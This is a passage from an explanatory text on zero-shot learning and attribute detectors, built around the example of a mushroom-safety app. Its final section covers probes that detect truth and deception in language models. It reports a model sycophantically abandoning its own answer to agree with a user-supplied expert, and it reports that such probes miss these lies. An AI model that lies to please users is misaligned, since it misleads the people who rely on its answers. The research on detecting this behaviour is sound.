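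Another remedy lowers the score of any category that is very similar to its ten nearest images. It cut the average loss from 15.1 to 7.4 points. In a check on one dataset, longer category descriptions didn't prevent the problem. Sato and colleagues distinguish this concentration of answers from hubness in the older sense because they count final predictions rather than near neighbours, but the effect on a copied label is the same.

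Their results also show why a tester shouldn't treat every frequently chosen category as a fault. One of the ten datasets, Caltech101, has far more pictures of some categories than of others. A different correction made CLIP's answers on this dataset slightly more concentrated and more accurate, because the concentration matched the uneven distribution of the pictures. It is more useful to compare how often the system chooses a category with how often that category occurs.

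Hubness also affects text search. *HypRAG* (2026) tested systems that search 100,000 passages, recording the top ten for each of 6,980 queries. In one version, 97.45% of the passages never appeared. Spreading the 69,800 places evenly would still have left out about 30%, but in this version just 2,550 passages filled them all, averaging about 27 places each. That version built its passage embeddings in an unusually bad way, and the design the paper recommends spread results far more evenly. Hubness in current models therefore depends a lot on how they build and compare embeddings, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

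### When the safety label comes from the match

The harm from a hub depends mainly on the hub's own label. Suppose that species A in the example is poisonous and the other three are edible. The app matches A's three photographs to B, so it labels them edible. It still gets the "poisonous" attribute right for seven photographs out of ten, because confusing one edible species with another leaves the label correct, but it misses every poisonous mushroom. If B were the only poisonous species, the app would catch all three of its photographs and raise four false alarms.

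In an example from Dinu and colleagues, the Italian word for "rapists" was a hub. Their system offered it as the translation of "killers", "abusers" and the first names Anders and Ragnar. After the correction, the system still offered it only for "rapists". Without the correction, an app that copied warnings from matched words would have attached the warning for "rapists" to both names.

Antihubs also need checking, because the app never shows the warning for a poisonous species that is never the nearest match, even if an expert filled in its row carefully. A tester can look for both hubs and antihubs by running a few hundred varied photographs through the app and listing the number of matches for each species next to its safety label. Edible species with far more matches than their real share deserve a closer look, as do poisonous species with none. The photographs don't need labels, but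 the tester needs some idea of how common each species is.

The deadly webcap has no row in the app's table, so every possible match is wrong. Removing hubs might keep a single label from covering all the mushrooms missing from the table, but only by spreading them over more incorrect species.

A separate yes-or-no detector for "poisonous" avoids this competition. It compares *w·x* with a threshold, so adding a hundred species to the table doesn't change its output. Radovanović and colleagues point out that hubness doesn't occur when neighbours are defined as points within a fixed distance of each other. A fixed threshold is similar in that no prototype has to score higher than the others. The evidence on hubs therefore doesn't count directly against attribute detectors, though they still have the faults described in the previous section.

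The distinction depends on how a detector works, though, not on what it is called. A detector that finds the most similar stored example and copies its label does a neighbour search, so hubs can affect it. One that uses CLIP to choose between "a poisonous mushroom" and "an edible mushroom" has two prototypes, *t₁* and *t₂*, and flags a photograph when *x·*(*t₁* − *t₂*) is above 0. This is a linear probe with a fixed threshold. A constant added to one phrase's score effectively moves that threshold, so the detector may flag nearly everything or nearly nothing while its AUC stays the same.

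## Testing familiar and new categories together

Most of the naming scores so far come from tests in which every photograph showed an unseen category and the system chose only among unseen categories. Shown a leopard, it could answer "seal" or "pig" but not "bobcat", a familiar animal that looks much more like a leopard. The mushroom app can't rule out familiar categories this way, because its users photograph field mushrooms as well as species that are new to it.

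Generalized zero-shot learning removes the hint by mixing photographs of seen and unseen categories in the test and letting the system answer with any category, seen or unseen. A person still has to supply a row of attributes for each unseen category, so suppose an expert has now added the webcap's full row to the app's table, including "poisonous: yes".

### The collapse on new animals

Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, measured how much limiting the possible answers to unseen animals had helped. They set aside 20% of the photographs of the forty familiar animals, mixed them with photographs of the ten unseen ones, and allowed all fifty names as answers. Besides DAP and IAP, they tested ConSE, a relative of IAP, and SynC, which builds a classifier for a new animal by combining classifiers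 learned from familiar ones.

| Method | Unseen animals, 10 possible answers | Unseen animals, 50 possible answers | Seen animals, 40 possible answers | Seen animals, 50 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 51.1% | 2.4% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| IAP | 56.3% | 1.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| ConSE | 63.7% | 9.5% | 76.9% | 75.9% |
| SynC | 73.4% | 0.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

SynC was the best method with the hint, but without the hint it scored below the 2% expected from guessing among fifty names. Accuracy on familiar animals hardly changed. Nearly all the photographs of new animals received the name of a familiar one.

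Training explains much of this. As Daghaghi, Medini and Shrivastava (2019) point out in *SDM-Net*, nothing teaches the system to score "leopard" highly, because no training photograph shows one. A bobcat classifier has also never been trained on leopards as examples of animals that aren't bobcats, so it hasn't learned to give them a low score. DAP may have a further problem because it multiplies 85 factors, one for each attribute. If a familiar animal's row fits the detectors' outputs 5% better than a new animal's on every attribute, its total score is 63 times as high.

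### Lowering the scores of familiar categories

Chao and colleagues' remedy, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant *γ* from the score of every seen category. If *f_c(x)* is the score of category *c* for photograph *x*, the system picks the category with the highest value of

*f_c(x)* − *γ* · [*c* is seen]

where the bracket is 1 for a seen category and 0 for an unseen one. A very large *γ* brings back the old test, because no familiar category can win.

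Suppose the app gives these scores to six photographs. For each webcap, the best familiar species is the field mushroom.

| Photograph | Best familiar species | Webcap | Lead of the familiar species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Chanterelle | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Penny bun | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Webcap 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Webcap 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Webcap 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

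With *γ* = 0, the app identifies the three familiar mushrooms correctly but mistakes all three webcaps for field mushrooms, and so labels them edible. Setting *γ* to 0.15 corrects one webcap without causing new errors. At 0.45, the app identifies all three webcaps correctly but mistakes the penny bun for a webcap, so its owner throws away an edible mushroom. Above 0.7, the app classifies every mushroom as a webcap.

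Each value of *γ* gives one accuracy for seen categories and one for unseen categories. Plotting all these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it, at most 1, measures how well a method can do on both at once. On the animals, SynC had an area of 0.583 and DAP 0.366. SynC was therefore better than DAP at recognizing the new animals, and its 0.4% accuracy on them came mostly from scores that were uniformly too high for familiar animals.

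To choose *γ*, the makers can divide the familiar species into five groups and treat each in turn as new. They could also base it on an estimate of how often users will photograph new species. *Mutually Causal Semantic Distillation Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) still uses an equivalent method, adding a constant to the scores of unseen categories.

No value of *γ* makes up for a poor description of the new category. In another experiment, Chao and colleagues replaced each bird's row of 312 attributes with the average embedding of a few photographs of that species. With two photographs per species, the area was 0.34, the same as with the attributes. With ten, it was 0.49, and an ordinary classifier trained on labelled photographs of every species reached 0.59. If the app's makers can get ten webcap photographs, these may help more than a longer list of attributes.

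### One score for both groups

*Zero-Shot Learning* repeated the test with more methods, on its repaired splits of the data. On the original animal photographs, DAP correctly named 88.7% of seen animals and 0.0% of unseen ones, while label embedding (ALE) correctly named 76.1% and 16.8%. When the seen animals were excluded as possible answers, DAP had scored 44.1% on the unseen ones and ALE 59.9%.

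To rank methods by a single number, the comparison uses the harmonic mean of the seen accuracy *s* and the unseen accuracy *u*:

*H* = 2*su* / (*s* + *u*)

The harmonic mean is 2 × 76.1 × 16.8 / (76.1 + 16.8), or 27.5, for label embedding and 0 for DAP. The ordinary averages, 46.5 and 44.4, would make the two methods look about equally good even though DAP almost never recognised a new animal.

### Inventing training examples

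Calibrated stacking changes the balance between the two groups but adds no knowledge about either. Xian, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning*, gave the classifier invented examples of the new categories to learn from. Their generator *G* takes some random numbers *z* and a category's row *c* and produces an image embedding, without ever drawing the image. The procedure has three steps:

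1. On the seen categories, a second network *D*, the critic, learns to score real embeddings *x* above invented ones, while the generator learns to fool it.
2. The trained generator receives the row of an unseen category, with fresh random numbers each time, and produces as many embeddings as the makers want.
3. An ordinary classifier trains on real embeddings of the seen categories and invented embeddings of the unseen ones.

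In step 1, training solves

min over *G*, and max over *D*, of E[*D(x, c)*] − E[*D(G(z, c), c)*] + *β*·*L*

together with a term that keeps the critic's scores from changing too abruptly. E stands for an average. *L* is the error of a classifier, trained on real photographs, when it tries to name the invented embeddings. It stops the generator from producing embeddings that look realistic but could belong to any animal.

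On the animals, invented examples raised label embedding's unseen accuracy from 16.8% to 47.6% and lowered its seen accuracy from 76.1% to 57.2%, for an *H* of 52.0. A standard classifier trained on the same mixture reached 57.9% on unseen animals and 61.4% on seen ones, for an *H* of 59.6. Some of the gain comes from shifting the balance between seen and unseen animals, which a constant could also have done. But label embedding also improved from 59.9% to 68.2% when only unseen animals were possible answers. That shift can't explain this improvement, so the invented examples must have improved the classifier itself.

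The makers need the list of new species and a row for each before the classifier's final training, so this method can't help with a mushroom nobody has described. The generator also learns only from familiar species. If every poisonous species in training had a cup, the generator may add traces of a cup to the webcaps it generates because their row includes "poisonous". Leaving "poisonous" out of the rows used for generation would remove that risk.

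Whether the trade is worth making depends on how common new species are, which *H* doesn't measure. If 1% of the photographs showed a new species, plain label embedding would name 75.5% of all photographs correctly, and the standard classifier with invented examples would name 61.4%. A developer who judged by overall accuracy would keep plain label embedding, even though it misses most of the new species.

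### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems do far better. In *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) vary the row they feed to the generator, because some collies are black and white and others are orange. They also adjust the rows to reflect which categories look alike. In *GenZSL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) build a new animal's embeddings from those of similar familiar animals, such as a zebra's from a horse's, and need only the new animal's name. In *ZeroDiff++*, Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2026) adapt their generator using unlabelled photographs of the new animals. The figures below are for the newer animal dataset and the 200 bird species.

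| System | Unseen animals | Seen animals | *H*, animals | *H*, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label embedding, from *Zero-Shot Learning* | 14.0% | 81.8% | 23.9 | 34.4 |
| CLIP, as tested by Ye and colleagues | 77.6% | 81.6% | 79.6 | 29.7 |
| Pu and colleagues | 82.1% | 85.0% | 83.5 | 77.4 |
| GenZSL | 86.1% | 88.7% | 87.4 | 57.4 |
| ZeroDiff++ | 90.7% | 93.9% | 92.3 | 85.4 |

The highest figures need the most caution. ZeroDiff++ adapts on the test photographs. It takes those of unseen animals as a separate group and guesses which unseen animal each one shows, so it has part of the information that testing familiar and new categories together is meant to withhold. With both steps that use these photographs switched off, *H* on the animals was 73.8 in one comparison. CLIP's training data probably included the "unseen" animals, as Ye and colleagues warn, and the same doubt applies to GenZSL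 because it uses CLIP's embeddings. CLIP's bird score also depends heavily on the set-up, since Pu and colleagues list it as 55.0 rather than 29.7.

The result from Pu and colleagues is easier to interpret. Their system reached 85.4% on the unseen animals when those were the only possible answers, and adding the familiar animals lowered its accuracy by just 3.3 points. Label embedding dropped by 48.5 points. But on photographs of scenes, with 645 familiar categories and 72 new ones, Pu and colleagues' system fell from 75.8% to 58.9%.

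Other results show that the animals are an easy case. *CAST* (2026) adds new categories to existing classifiers. Even when familiar categories were excluded as answers, most versions correctly named 60–80% of unseen animals but only 22–36% of unseen birds. According to the paper, this is because the familiar animals cover the new animals' attributes well, while the fine distinctions between birds often have no counterpart among the familiar species. *On Aligning Hierarchical Standardized Embedding for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2026) reports *H* values of 67.3, 31.6 and 18.6 on three collections of videos with sound.

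The collapse seen in older models can also occur in a newer kind. Ye and colleagues tested a 2023 method that labels a photograph with the category from which a generator can best reconstruct it. It named 76.4% of unseen animals correctly when they were the only possible answers, but 6.4% when familiar animals were also possible.

### Familiar labels on new things

At worst, such a mistake leads the app to give a webcap the field mushroom's "edible" label. A confidence score may not reveal this. Many classifiers compute confidence with softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If a field mushroom gets scores of 9, 6 and 5 for three species, the confidence in the best match is 94%. If a webcap fits all three much worse, with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is still 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

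A direct "poisonous" detector doesn't choose from a list of species, but it also needs to be tested on familiar and new species together. Its scores may be lower for all new species, as they were for the thin rings. Suppose it gives familiar species 0.9 if poisonous and 0.5 if edible, and new species 0.4 if poisonous and 0.1 if edible. The AUC is 1 within each group but 0.75 for an equal mixture of all four kinds, because the new poisonous species score below the familiar edible ones.

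### Naming the item or flagging it as unknown

The app could instead decline to name a mushroom that seems new. This requires a novelty score, and simple ones have performed poorly. Chao and colleagues tested two for deciding whether a photograph shows a seen or an unseen animal. The first measured how well the photograph fitted the spread of examples around each familiar animal. The second compared the photograph's distance from the nearest familiar examples with the typical distances around those examples. With SynC, the area under the curve was 0.424 for the first score and 0.373 for the second, against 0.583 for calibrated stacking.

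In *Zero-Shot Learning*, adding a novelty detector to one method raised its accuracy on unseen animals from 0.9% to 8.4% but lowered it on unseen birds from 7.2% to 4.7%. The detector had extra information about which images were new.

Calibrated stacking can't replace a flag because it still picks a name from the list. For a species with no row, raising *γ* only makes the app more likely to choose another new species. Wah and Belongie's detector of unfamiliar birds addressed this harder case but did only modestly better than guessing.

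An imperfect flag can still be worth having if missing a danger does enough harm. Suppose the app receives 1,000 photographs. Ten show mushrooms of species with no row, and two of those ten mushrooms are poisonous. Without a flag, the app mistakes all ten for familiar edible species. The flag catches 80% of the new species and wrongly stops 10% of the 990 familiar mushrooms, so an expert, who is always right, must check 107 photographs at a cost of 2 each.

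| | Always name | Flag and check |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms called edible, on average | 2 | 0.4 |
| Photographs for the expert | 0 | 107 |
| Total cost if each missed danger costs 10,000 | 20,000 | 4,214 |
| Total cost if each missed danger costs 100 | 200 | 254 |

For mushrooms the flag is clearly worthwhile, though 99 of its 107 alarms are false and users may start to ignore it. For a mistake with a penalty of 100, such as letting through an annoying advertisement, always answering leads to a slightly lower total penalty than using the flag.

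This calculation assumes that the flag catches poisonous and harmless new species equally often. But a novelty score is most likely to miss a new species that closely resembles a familiar one, and people are most likely to eat a poisonous mushroom if it looks like a field mushroom. If both poisonous species in the example are look-alikes that the flag misses, it still sends 107 photographs to the expert but prevents no poisonings. The makers should therefore hold out some poisonous look-alikes and report how many the flag catches, separately from its average.

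## Estimating the error on categories without labels

The novelty flag's value depends on how often it catches new species, which the makers can't measure without labelled photographs of those species. The "poisonous" detector has the same problem. The makers know its error rates on familiar species and would like to assume that the rates stay the same on new ones.

If that assumption is wrong, the detector's output may not reveal it. Suppose the detector flags 90% of poisonous mushrooms and 10% of edible ones among familiar species. In a new genus, it still flags 10% of the edible ones but only 50% of the poisonous ones. If 100 of 1,000 photographs of this genus show poisonous mushrooms, the detector flags 50 of those and 90 of the edible ones. The makers see only the total of 140. Using the old rates, they would estimate that 50 of the mushrooms are poisonous, because 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 950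 = 140. They would conclude that the detector missed 5 poisonous mushrooms, when it actually missed 50.

### Carrying error rates over from familiar categories

In *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, Dinesh Jayaraman and Kristen Grauman built a naming system that relies on this assumption. It uses decision trees, which sort items through a series of tests, such as whether the score for "grey" is above 0.5. They trained the trees on the rows of the class-attribute table because they had no photographs of the unseen categories to use.

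In a simple version, the row for "elephant" includes "grey", so the whole row goes down the "yes" branch. That would be enough if the detectors were perfect. The full version first measures each detector's error rates on 20% of the labelled photographs of seen categories. If the "grey" detector fires on only 60% of grey things, 0.6 of the elephant goes down the "yes" branch and 0.4 down the "no" branch. Further down the tree, the system measures the rates only on photographs that took the same path, because the detectors' errors are often correlated. Trees grown this way tend to split on attributes that the detectors read reliably, and they never use a detector that fires equally often with and without its attribute.

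Jayaraman and Grauman also ran the system with error rates measured on the unseen categories. This required labels that a real user wouldn't have, but it shows how much better the system would do if it knew the true rates.

| Naming method | Unseen animals | Unseen objects | Unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 40.5% | 18.1% | 52.5% |
| Trees that treat detectors as perfect | 36.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
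| Trees with error rates from seen categories | 43.0% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Trees with true error rates on unseen categories | 54.2% | 33.5% | 66.7% |

Using rates from familiar categories worked much better than using none, closing 80% of the gap between the second row and the last on scenes, 64% on objects and 36% on animals. A little of the gain on animals and objects came from a separate allowance for wrong entries in the table. The share may be highest for scenes because Jayaraman and Grauman picked the ten unseen scenes at random from 717, so most of them probably closely resembled scenes in training.

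The last two rows use the same detectors and the same kind of tree, but their scores differ by 7.5 to 11.2 points. The detectors' errors on new categories must therefore have differed enough from their errors on familiar ones to change many answers. Some of the difference may have arisen because the trees in the last row could adapt to quirks of the photographs they were tested on. The scores also measure naming, so they don't show which detectors got worse.

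Jayaraman and Grauman tried measuring the error rates on the seen categories that most resemble the new ones, and found that it made a negligible difference. One likely reason is that the detectors had trained on those categories too. The 20% sample consisted of new photographs of familiar animals, which is the easiest kind of test, and choosing leopard-like animals from it doesn't make it harder.

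Holding out whole categories would give a more realistic estimate, but the number of categories would limit its precision. Suppose the app's makers hold out ten genera in turn and the detector works on all ten. If a new genus is like a random draw from the same pool, the detector could still fail on as many as 26% of genera, because a detector with that failure rate would pass all ten tests about 5% of the time. To lower that limit to 5%, the makers would need to test 59 genera without a failure.

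### An early guarantee and its assumptions

In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009) proved what they believed to be the first mathematical guarantee for recognising categories missing from the training data. Their system has a linear detector for each yes-or-no attribute and picks the category whose attribute values differ from the detectors' outputs in the fewest places.

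The proof starts from how far apart the rows are. If no other row is close to the right one, the system can get several attributes wrong and still find the right name. Let *τ* be the number of mistakes it can make while keeping the chance that a wrong row is at least as close below *γ*. With *p* attributes, each detector may then be wrong in a share *τ*/*p* of cases. A standard result from learning theory gives the number of labelled examples that a detector needs to reach this error rate with probability 1 − *δ*:

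*M* ≥ (*p*/*τ*) [4 log(2/*δ*) + 8(*d* + 1) log(13*p*/*τ*)]

where *d* is the number of features that describe each item. The system then names a new item correctly with probability

(1 − *δ*)^*p* · *B* · (1 − *γ*)

where *B* is the chance that *p* detectors, erring independently, make at most *τ* mistakes between them.

Suppose there are 80 attributes and the system can tolerate 8 mistakes, so each detector may be wrong 10% of the time. With embeddings of 2,048 numbers and *δ* = 0.001, the formula requires about 1.15 million labelled examples per detector (taking logarithms to base 2). *B* is 0.59, because an error rate of 10% produces eight mistakes on average, which is the limit. With *γ* = 0.01, the guaranteed accuracy is 54%. Bounds of this type tend to be very pessimistic, and real detectors usually need far fewer examples.

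The more serious problem is that learning theory guarantees the 10% only for items from the same source as the training examples, but Palatucci and colleagues apply it to new categories as well. They therefore assume that the error rate carries over to new categories, which is what the app's makers want to find out. In the example with the new genus, the detector missed 10% of familiar poisonous mushrooms and 50% of new ones, and no number of familiar examples would have ruled that out.

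Mazzetto and colleagues object to three other assumptions in the proof. The first is that a system can learn each attribute independently, although attributes are often correlated. The second is that all items in a category have exactly the same attributes. The third is that the categories come from a distribution that the makers can sample, much like the pool of genera above.

Palatucci and colleagues tested a related system on brain scans of nine people who were thinking about 60 different words. The attributes were answers to 218 questions, such as whether you can hold the thing. After training on 58 words, the system could tell the other two apart 80.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the 60 words came in 12 groups of five, so a held-out animal always had at least three other animals in training. In a harder test with about 940 possible words, the system did well on animals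 and vehicles but often badly on furniture and insects, so a single average error rate would have been misleading for both pairs.

### New categories with unfamiliar attributes

A later guarantee does allow for a difference between training and use. Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, use a scoring function like that of label embedding, which measures how well a photograph fits a row of attributes. They treat each pairing of a photograph with a row as one item that either matches or doesn't. The new categories have new rows, so their pairs differ from the training pairs. An existing theorem about learning from one source of data and predicting on another then gives

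error on new pairs ≤ error on training pairs + difference between the two sets of pairs + *λ* + a term for limited data

where *λ* reflects how badly the best single linear rule would do on both sets together.

If the new categories have the same rows as the old ones, the difference is zero. If *λ* is also zero, the result is the ordinary guarantee for a classifier on familiar data. At the other extreme, every new row is orthogonal to every old one, which means that no attribute is present in both a familiar category and a new one. Romera-Paredes and Torr prove that the right-hand side is then greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because no error rate can exceed 1. Mazzetto and colleagues go further and describe the error in this case as arbitrarily large in the worst case.

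A small example shows why learning fails. Suppose the familiar species have only gills and rings, and the new ones have only pores and scales. No training photograph has a row with pores or scales, so the training formula leaves the weights for both attributes at zero. Every new species then gets a score of zero on every photograph.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. The webcap has gills, as do three of the familiar species. Romera-Paredes and Torr leave open how to calculate the difference from the rows in such cases. They also assume that photographs of old and new categories come from the same distribution, which rules out a change in how the attribute looks. Calculating *λ* requires the correct labels for the new categories. If poison looks so different in a new genus that no single rule works for both old and new species, *λ* is large, but the makers cannot know this.

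### Errors that come from the table

Mazzetto and colleagues separate naming errors by cause. Reading errors occur when the detectors misjudge the attributes of new items. Table errors occur when the table's rows don't hold enough information to tell the new categories apart, even with perfect detectors. Mazzetto and colleagues bound only the table errors, because reading errors can be arbitrarily large without strong assumptions.

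The table states how often each attribute occurs in a category, but it doesn't state which attributes occur together. Many different populations of items therefore fit the same table. For each population there is a best possible naming rule, and the bound *Q* is the error of that rule in the worst population. Let *q*(*v*, *j*) be the share of all items that belong to category *j* and have the combination of attributes *v*. The best rule gives each combination the name of its most common category, so

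1 − *Q* = min Σ_v max_j *q*(*v*, *j*)

where the minimum covers all populations that fit the table and have equally many items in each of the *k* categories. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly.

In the worst population for the earlier example, with two categories, two attributes and a table full of one-halves, two combinations occur, and the most common category for each accounts for a quarter of all items. The sum is therefore 1/2, and *Q* is 1/2. Mazzetto and colleagues also prove that some rule has an error of at most *Q* on every population that fits the table, though it may have to choose at random for certain combinations.

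The calculation quickly becomes too large. Ten animals and 15 attributes require 327,680 shares, and with all 85 attributes the number is about 4 × 10²⁶. For two equally common categories, though, there is a simple formula:

*Q* = ½ (1 − the largest difference between the two rows)

Suppose three attributes each occur in 80% of the photographs of one species and 20% of the photographs of another. The largest difference is 0.6, so *Q* is 0.2, the same as for a rule that uses only one attribute. If the attributes occurred independently within each species, a majority vote of the three would be wrong only 10.4% of the time. But the table also fits a population in which the three always occur together, and then the second and third add no information.

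Mazzetto and colleagues compared the bound with the errors of real systems, including DAP and label embedding, using up to 15 attributes. The systems' errors could be far higher than the bound, most probably because of reading errors. Training and testing the systems on artificial data generated from the worst population removed most of the reading errors, and their errors then came close to the bound.

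The bound was more useful for predicting which categories a system would confuse. For each pair of categories, the short formula gives a measure of difficulty. Mazzetto and colleagues averaged this measure over the mistakes a system made, and divided by the average for mistakes made at random. The ratio was between about 3 and 5 in 23 of 24 combinations of system and dataset. The exception, at 1.2, was a system that named only 16.5% of objects correctly. These results don't prove that the table caused the confusions, because animals with similar rows often look alike, and detectors may misread them for that reason. But the app's makers could use the formula before they have any photographs, to list which poisonous and edible species the app is likely to confuse with each other.

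However, a low value isn't a sign of safety. The webcap has no ring and the field mushroom has one, so the largest difference between their rows is 1 and *Q* is 0. Deadly webcaps often have the remains of a cobweb-like veil on the stem. If the "ring" detector detects these remains as a ring, the app will classify every webcap as a field mushroom, even though the bound on the table error is zero.

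Another limitation is that the bound concerns errors in naming the mushroom, whereas the app's user wants to know whether it is poisonous. Mazzetto and colleagues handle missing table entries by dropping the constraints for those entries. We could therefore calculate the bound with the webcap's "poisonous" entry blank, but that wouldn't determine whether the webcap is poisonous.

### Assumptions that would limit reading errors

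If the detector flags none of the photographs from a new genus, its error rate on them could be anywhere from 0% to 100% when the photographs are unlabelled. Any upper limit below 100% therefore requires an assumption that connects the new genus to the old ones.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, provide one set of assumptions that is strong enough. They study new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a waterbird photographed on land when the training set has waterbirds only on water and landbirds in both places. They assume that a given combination of attributes produces the same kinds of image in training and in use. They also assume that each attribute makes a separate contribution to the image:

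*p*(*x* | *z*) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ *Eᵢ*(*x*, *zᵢ*))

where *x* is the image, *zᵢ* is the value of attribute *i*, and *Eᵢ* is a function that depends on that attribute alone. A system can then work out the missing combination by arithmetic on the ones it has:

waterbird on land = waterbird on water − landbird on water + landbird on land

Mahajan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data, their method makes the best possible predictions for every combination that such sums can produce when their weights add up to 1. They also prove that this limit is necessary, so the guarantee does not extend to other combinations.

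No weighted sum of the mushroom app's training rows gives the webcap's row. In the five training species, "cup at base" and "poisonous" always have the same value, so they also agree in every weighted sum of the rows, but the webcap is poisonous and has no cup. Adding the devil's bolete and St George's mushroom to the training set would fix this. The devil's bolete is poisonous but has no gills, ring or cup, and St George's mushroom is edible and has gills but no ring or cup. The webcap's row would then equal the devil's bolete row plus the St George's mushroom row minus the penny bun row. The app's makers can choose which species to add to the training set in this way.

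It still wouldn't give them a guarantee. That would require a webcap to look like a typical mushroom with the same four listed attributes, but members of its genus share many features that aren't in the table. Adding a column for the genus doesn't help, because the theory doesn't cover attribute values that never occurred in training.

The method worked well on new combinations in tests by Mahajan and colleagues, who removed one combination at a time from the training data and measured accuracy on whichever combination the system then handled worst.

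| Dataset | Ordinary training | Their method | Their method, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 7.5% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

Ordinary training can fail badly on a combination even when each part is familiar. The new method was still 16 points worse on the sentence pairs than when it had examples of every combination.

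*A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) analyses how models such as CLIP link images to labels indirectly, through captions. Part of the error comes from information about the label that the image contains but a caption would leave out. Another part comes from the mismatch between the phrases a user writes for each label and the captions that really go with it. In one test, using real captions instead of standard phrases raised accuracy by almost 15 points, but this required captions from the categories in question, which a system's makers wouldn't have for a new danger.

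Mehta and Harchaoui also assume that a given image would get the same kinds of caption in pretraining and in use. When the mix of images changes, one way they limit the resulting error is by assuming a maximum for how much more common any image is in use than in pretraining. If webcaps are 1,000 times as common among the app's photographs as on the web, the limit on the error from imperfect pretraining can be 1,000 times as high, so an average error of 0.1% in pretraining allows 100% in use. If webcaps never occurred in pretraining, there is no maximum and this argument gives no limit.

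Labels from the new category make these assumptions unnecessary. If an expert checks 59 randomly chosen photographs from the new genus and the detector is right on all of them, its error rate there is below 5% with 95% confidence. For a single species that is always poisonous, the expert only has to identify the species once.

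## Testing detectors of truth and deception on new domains

For truth and deception, researchers can measure the error on new categories directly, because they can label texts from many domains and hold some of them out. The detector is usually a linear probe on the numbers that one layer of a language model produces for each word or part of a word, either averaged over the text or taken from its end. Researchers fit the probe on texts labelled true or false, then apply it to another domain, which may be a new topic, type of task or kind of lie.

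These are zero-shot attribute tests with domains in place of animals. They are closer to the mushroom app than most zero-shot studies are, because researchers score the attribute itself and don't describe the new domain to the system. Each domain also contains both true and false texts, so a probe can't succeed in training just by recognising the domain.

An important limit of the comparison is that the domain is new only to the probe, as with CLIP and the held-out containers. The language model has usually read a lot about that domain in pretraining.

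### Simple facts and five kinds of truth

Some of the evidence for a general truth direction comes from simple statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical elements. On one topic, the probes had an AUC of 1.0 with the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model was given random weights, so the probes weren't creating the distinction themselves.

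Probe transfer to negated statements ("Paris is not the capital of France") depended on the model. It failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, a small, older model, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model tested. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, and the negated statements were about the same facts as the training set.

Question answering was a harder test. Probes trained on the simple statements generally did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. When Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter a model's answers to trivia questions, the share of correct answers rose from 55.3% to 64.1%. The filter kept 80.3% of the answers, including about 65% of the wrong ones.

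Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer among five kinds of truth, using the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story
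- ethical, where the model's reply calls a described action wrong or not wrong

Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The domains cover very different subjects, so a probe that had only learned to recognise true statements about geography wouldn't have transferred this well.

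### Lies told to please the user

The same probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science questions with no other context. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert who stated a preferred answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. For comparison, they used cases in which the expert preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both groups, so a probe can't identify the lies by detecting agreement alone.

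Each example in a second test set has an instruction to play a dishonest person, followed by a true or false statement. The user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. Probes trained on ordinary truth had AUCs of about 0.55 on both test sets, hardly better than guessing.

The probe trained on this second set did even worse on the five ordinary kinds of truth, with an AUC of about 0.28. A user who checked the texts with the highest lie scores first would mostly be reading true ones. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of true statements would catch only about 2% of false ones, compared with 10% for random flagging. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to about 0.72, but the user would need labelled texts from the new domain to know to reverse them.

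The labels explain much of this result. In training, true statements counted as lies, so a probe that had learned literal truth perfectly would have scored 0 on ordinary statements. The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying because those labels match what people normally mean by a lie.

Part of that failure seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. In two Llama models, the AUC of probes for ordinary truth on sycophantic lies fell from 0.74 before this training to 0.62 and 0.59 after it. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only with a different probe setting. A developer who tests a probe on the raw model therefore needs to test it again on the finished assistant.

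### New tasks

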